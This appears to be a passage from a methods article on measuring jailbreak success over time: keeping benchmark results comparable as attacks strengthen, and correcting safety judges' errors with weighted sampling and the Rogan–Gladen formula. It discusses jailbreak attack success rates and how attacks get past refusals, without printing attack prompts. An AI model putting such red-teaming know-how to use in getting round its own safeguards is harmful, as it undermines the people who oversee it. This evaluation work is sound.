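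Garbled text may also come from a model's defences. A method called circuit breakers trains a model to produce nonsense when it starts to generate unsafe content. If a judge labels that nonsense harmful, it will count the attack as successful even though the defence worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test judges on this kind of output.

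## Can a benchmark use stronger attacks and stay comparable?

In an invented example, a benchmark's attacks succeeded last year on 12 per cent of requests to a closed model. This year the same attacks succeed on 2 per cent of requests to the model's successor, so the team develops new attacks, which succeed on 30 per cent. If the team publishes 12 per cent for last year and 30 per cent for this year, readers will probably conclude that the new model is less safe, although the old attacks suggest the opposite.

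The published figures differ in both the model and the attacks. To separate the two effects, the team needs a result for every combination:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 12% | 2% |
| New attacks | Unknown | 30% |

The comparison depends on how often the new attacks would have succeeded against last year's model, which is unknown. If they would have succeeded on 60 per cent of requests, the new model is safer under both sets of attacks. If they would have succeeded on 20 per cent, the new model resists the old attacks better but the new ones worse, which could happen if the developer had trained it to refuse the old ones.

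The team can run the stronger attacks on last year's model only while the developer still serves it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because developers often update or retire them without notice.

### Guessing the missing figure

One can guess how the new attacks would have done against last year's model by assuming that the odds of success differ between the two models by the same factor under both sets of attacks. The factor can't apply to the percentages, because six times 30 per cent is 180 per cent. Under the old attacks, the odds of success were about 6.7 times as high for last year's model as for the new one. If the same held for the new attacks, they would have succeeded on about 74 per cent of requests to last year's model.

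*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that assumption. The study's 150 small models, each with 1 billion parameters, all received the same safety training. Some shared a pretraining run (the initial training on a large body of text), and others came from separate runs on the same data with a different random seed. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67 per cent of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in the seed. Two generations of a commercial model usually differ in much more than a seed, so results from one set of attacks may be a poor guide to results from another.

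The same experiment points to a bias against the newer model. Chang and colleagues picked the 10 per cent of prompts that most often got past one model's refusals. These prompts got past a second model, from another run on the same data, about 7 per cent less often. If a team develops new attacks against this year's model, they may likewise work less well on last year's simply because of how the team found them.

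A short test before the model is retired would be better than a guess. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) combines a model's results on a few queries with a prediction based on other models. The model's own results get an average weight of 17 per cent in the combined estimate with one query and 84 per cent with 50. The combined estimate did at least as well as either part alone at every number of queries tested.

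### Designs that preserve a comparison

The simplest design is an overlap period, in which the team runs both old and new attacks on every model it can still reach. This fills the empty cell if the new attacks are ready in time. If they aren't, the overlap still helps the following year, because the team can fairly compare last year's model with this year's on the old attacks, and this year's with next year's on the new ones. It still can't compare last year's model with next year's on the same attacks. The overlap also roughly doubles the number of queries, which increases the risk of suspension on a closed service. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they ran their original and rebuilt attack sets on the same ten models to see whether the rankings held.

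A team can add a few open-weight models to every round as anchors, since it can keep their weights indefinitely. If the new attacks succeed three times as often as the old ones on the anchors, most of the rise on a closed model probably comes from the attacks. But results on the anchors can't fill the closed model's empty cell, for the reasons Chang and colleagues' results suggest.

Later teams also tend to make more attempts, which reporting success by budget can account for. If each team records every attempt in order, readers can compare two models at one, ten or 100 attempts per request, even when one test ran for longer. This requires more record-keeping and a choice of what to count, because queries, computing time and expert hours have no natural common unit.

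The sampling settings also have to stay fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues plotted this kind of curve for 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, which control how random a model's responses are. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the individual requests' chances of success changed considerably. Two tests run at different temperatures can therefore have similar success rates for one attempt but different rates for 50. The curve also depended on whether the final judge or a separate scorer chose the response to be scored.

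A benchmark can also combine a fixed core, which keeps results comparable over time, with a renewable part that keeps up with newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline suits this design because a team can keep the underlying harmful requests and replace only the attacked versions. Comparing the two parts can also reveal training on the test. If attack success falls sharply on the core but not on fresh requests made by the same methods, the developer has probably trained the model on the core or something very like it.

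The core has to be fairly large, because a few hundred requests yield too few harmful completions to rank models that refuse nearly everything. A small core might still show whether the model behind a service has changed. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 50 random prompts, and the refusal rates were enough to identify a model's pretraining run among 75 candidates 98 per cent of the time. Their models refused some prompts and answered others, whereas a closed model that refuses nearly all of them would have a much less distinctive pattern of refusals.

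Finally, the team can store the responses and publish them, or give other researchers controlled access. If a better judge appears, the team can then run it on both the old and new responses and revise every figure, which keeps the results comparable. People can also label the responses after the model is no longer available. But the stored responses won't cover attacks that nobody ran, and keeping them carries the same risks as any collection of harmful text.

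### Labelling responses that the judge did not flag

All of these designs still rely on a judge, and people can check only some of its verdicts. Most unflagged responses are refusals, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked only the flagged ones to save its labelling budget. This method measures precision but leaves recall unknown because nobody looks for the harmful completions that the judge missed, a problem medical researchers call verification bias.

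The problem has come up in other uses of language models. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined a model that labelled job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so checking only those would have revealed few errors. But the model tended to miss remote jobs when a long posting mentioned remote work only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. A safety judge could similarly miss harmful help near the end of a long response.

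Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 responses, and people read all 600 and find 180 harmful completions. They also read 500 of the 9,400 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find two more. Each response in that sample stands for $9{,}400/500=18.8$ responses, so the estimated number of missed harmful completions is

$$\frac{2}{500}\times 9{,}400\approx 38.$$

The estimated total is about 218 harmful completions, so the judge's recall is $180/218$, or about 83 per cent. Without the weighting, the team would have divided 180 by the 182 harmful completions that people actually saw, and reported a recall of 99 per cent.

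The estimate is still very uncertain, because it depends on two responses. An exact 95 per cent interval for the share of unflagged responses that are harmful runs from about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, which corresponds to 5 to 135 missed completions and a recall of 98 to 57 per cent. If the team had read 2,000 unflagged responses and found eight harmful ones, the interval for recall would have narrowed to about 71 to 92 per cent. Two labelling errors in 500 would also be enough to create both of the apparent misses, so several people should reread any unflagged response labelled harmful.

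The team can concentrate its checks where the judge is most likely to have missed harm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides responses into groups by stated confidence, samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are poor, because they only define the groups. But the team also has to read enough of the group that looks safe. If it read 100 of 9,000 confident "harmless" verdicts and found no harm, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 270 missed completions in that group, more than the judge caught.

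Chang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to audit their own judge, WildGuard. In their first audit, WildGuard and a second guard disagreed on 40 per cent of the 1,200 sampled responses. WildGuard judged 76 per cent of the sample correctly, but its estimated accuracy rose to 88 per cent after weighting, because disagreements were much rarer in the full data. For two of the 15 models, changing only the label on the most heavily weighted response would have pushed the estimated accuracy below their minimum of 75 per cent.

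In a second audit, of 400 responses to attacked requests, Chang and colleagues measured how often models failed to refuse, whether or not the answer was harmful. The rate was 54.9 per cent by WildGuard's labels and 29.7 per cent by human labels. WildGuard's precision was 52.8 per cent and its recall 97.7 per cent, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) found the opposite with an automated judge of computer-aided design edits. Two experts checked 800 weighted records, and on three of the systems tested the judge's precision was perfect while its recall fell as the systems became more difficult. A team can't know which way its judge errs until it has sampled both its positive and its negative verdicts.

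### Correcting a rate for judge error

If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. The usual formula comes from work by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening in 1978:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{apparent rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an apparent rate of 6.7 per cent, the corrected rate is

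$$\frac{0.067+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.017}{0.85}=0.02.$$

The attacks really succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and most of the flagged responses were false alarms.

At such a low rate, the answer depends almost entirely on specificity. The table keeps the apparent rate at 6.7 per cent and the sensitivity at 0.90:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.4% |
| 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.0% |
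| 0.96 | 3.1% |
| 0.97 | 4.3% |

Raising the sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 would only lower the corrected rate from 2.3 to 1.8 per cent. But if the team had estimated a specificity of 0.95 from 250 harmless responses, the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.92 to 0.97, which includes nearly every specificity in the table and some lower ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. They also derive a rule for dividing the human labels between harmless and harmful responses, which in this example gives about ten harmless responses for every harmful one. A team measuring recall needs the reverse, with most labels on harmful completions, which are scarce.

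They also ask when the correction is worth using at all, since the same people could simply label a random sample of the responses and ignore the judge. We can compare the options for 500 human labels, a true rate of 2 per cent and the judge above. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth:

| Use of 500 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
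| Measure the judge's errors on 250 harmful and 250 harmless responses, then correct | 1.6 |
| The same, divided by Lee and colleagues' rule | 1.2 |
| Label a random sample and ignore the judge | 0.6 |
| Label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged responses, then weight | 0.3 |

These figures come from Lee and colleagues' variance formula and the standard formulas for random and weighted samples, with the judge run on 10,000 responses. The correction does worse than ignoring the judge. It would do better with a more accurate judge or a harmful rate near 50 per cent. At 2 per cent, the judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 98 per cent each just to match the result without it. In Lee and colleagues' own test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on another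 benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Weighted sampling has the smallest error because it uses the judge's verdicts to choose which responses people check. Its advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because 250 unflagged responses would usually contain at most one harmful completion, which would leave the upper limit on the rate fairly high.

### Reusing old labels

The correction is more attractive when a team already has labels from another benchmark. Suppose 45 per cent of the responses on that benchmark are harmful, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity there as on the closed model's responses. The team can then measure the judge's error rates on the benchmark and apply the formula to the closed model's responses, even though only 2 per cent of those are harmful. The prior-odds correction for individual probabilities relies on the same kind of assumption.

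Other corrections need labels from data with a similar harmful rate. One is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the judge's rate on all the responses and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a labelled sample. Another is to multiply the judge's rate by its precision, as Gao suggests and as Chang and colleagues did to lower their average non-refusal rate from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent. Both work if the labelled sample comes from the responses under study. With labels from the balanced benchmark in this example, they would go badly wrong:

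| Method | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 6.7% |
| Multiply by precision on the balanced benchmark | 6.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the balanced benchmark | 8.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they changed the true rate in the labelled data but not in the test data, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

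That result depends on the judge making each kind of error equally often in both datasets. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example where this doesn't hold. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and both 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but only by 12.7 and 11.5 points.

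The correction made things worse because its formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This quantity, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Gemma's biology answers it was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. When Fiedler measured the judges' errors separately for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. An improved version of prediction-powered inference, which relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points.

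This problem can occur even when a check of the judge looks reassuring. On maths questions the two models were almost level, and the difference in $J$ between them could have been chance. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for every model, with its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when $J$ is low or differs between models.

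The correction also fails when a judge flags very little. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier with a specificity of 0.968 and sets the result to zero whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2 per cent, because the formula would give a negative number. Nor can the formula recover a defect rate from a judge that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with commercial AI agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

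*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for use when human labels are few. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled sample. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates vary less. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The method still needs human labels for responses from the model under test.

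For the benchmark at the start of this section, the safest plan is to label flagged and unflagged responses separately for each combination of model and attack. At 500 labels per combination, the full table needs 2,000. The team can finish labeling after last year's model is retired, as long as it has run both sets of attacks and saved the responses by then.
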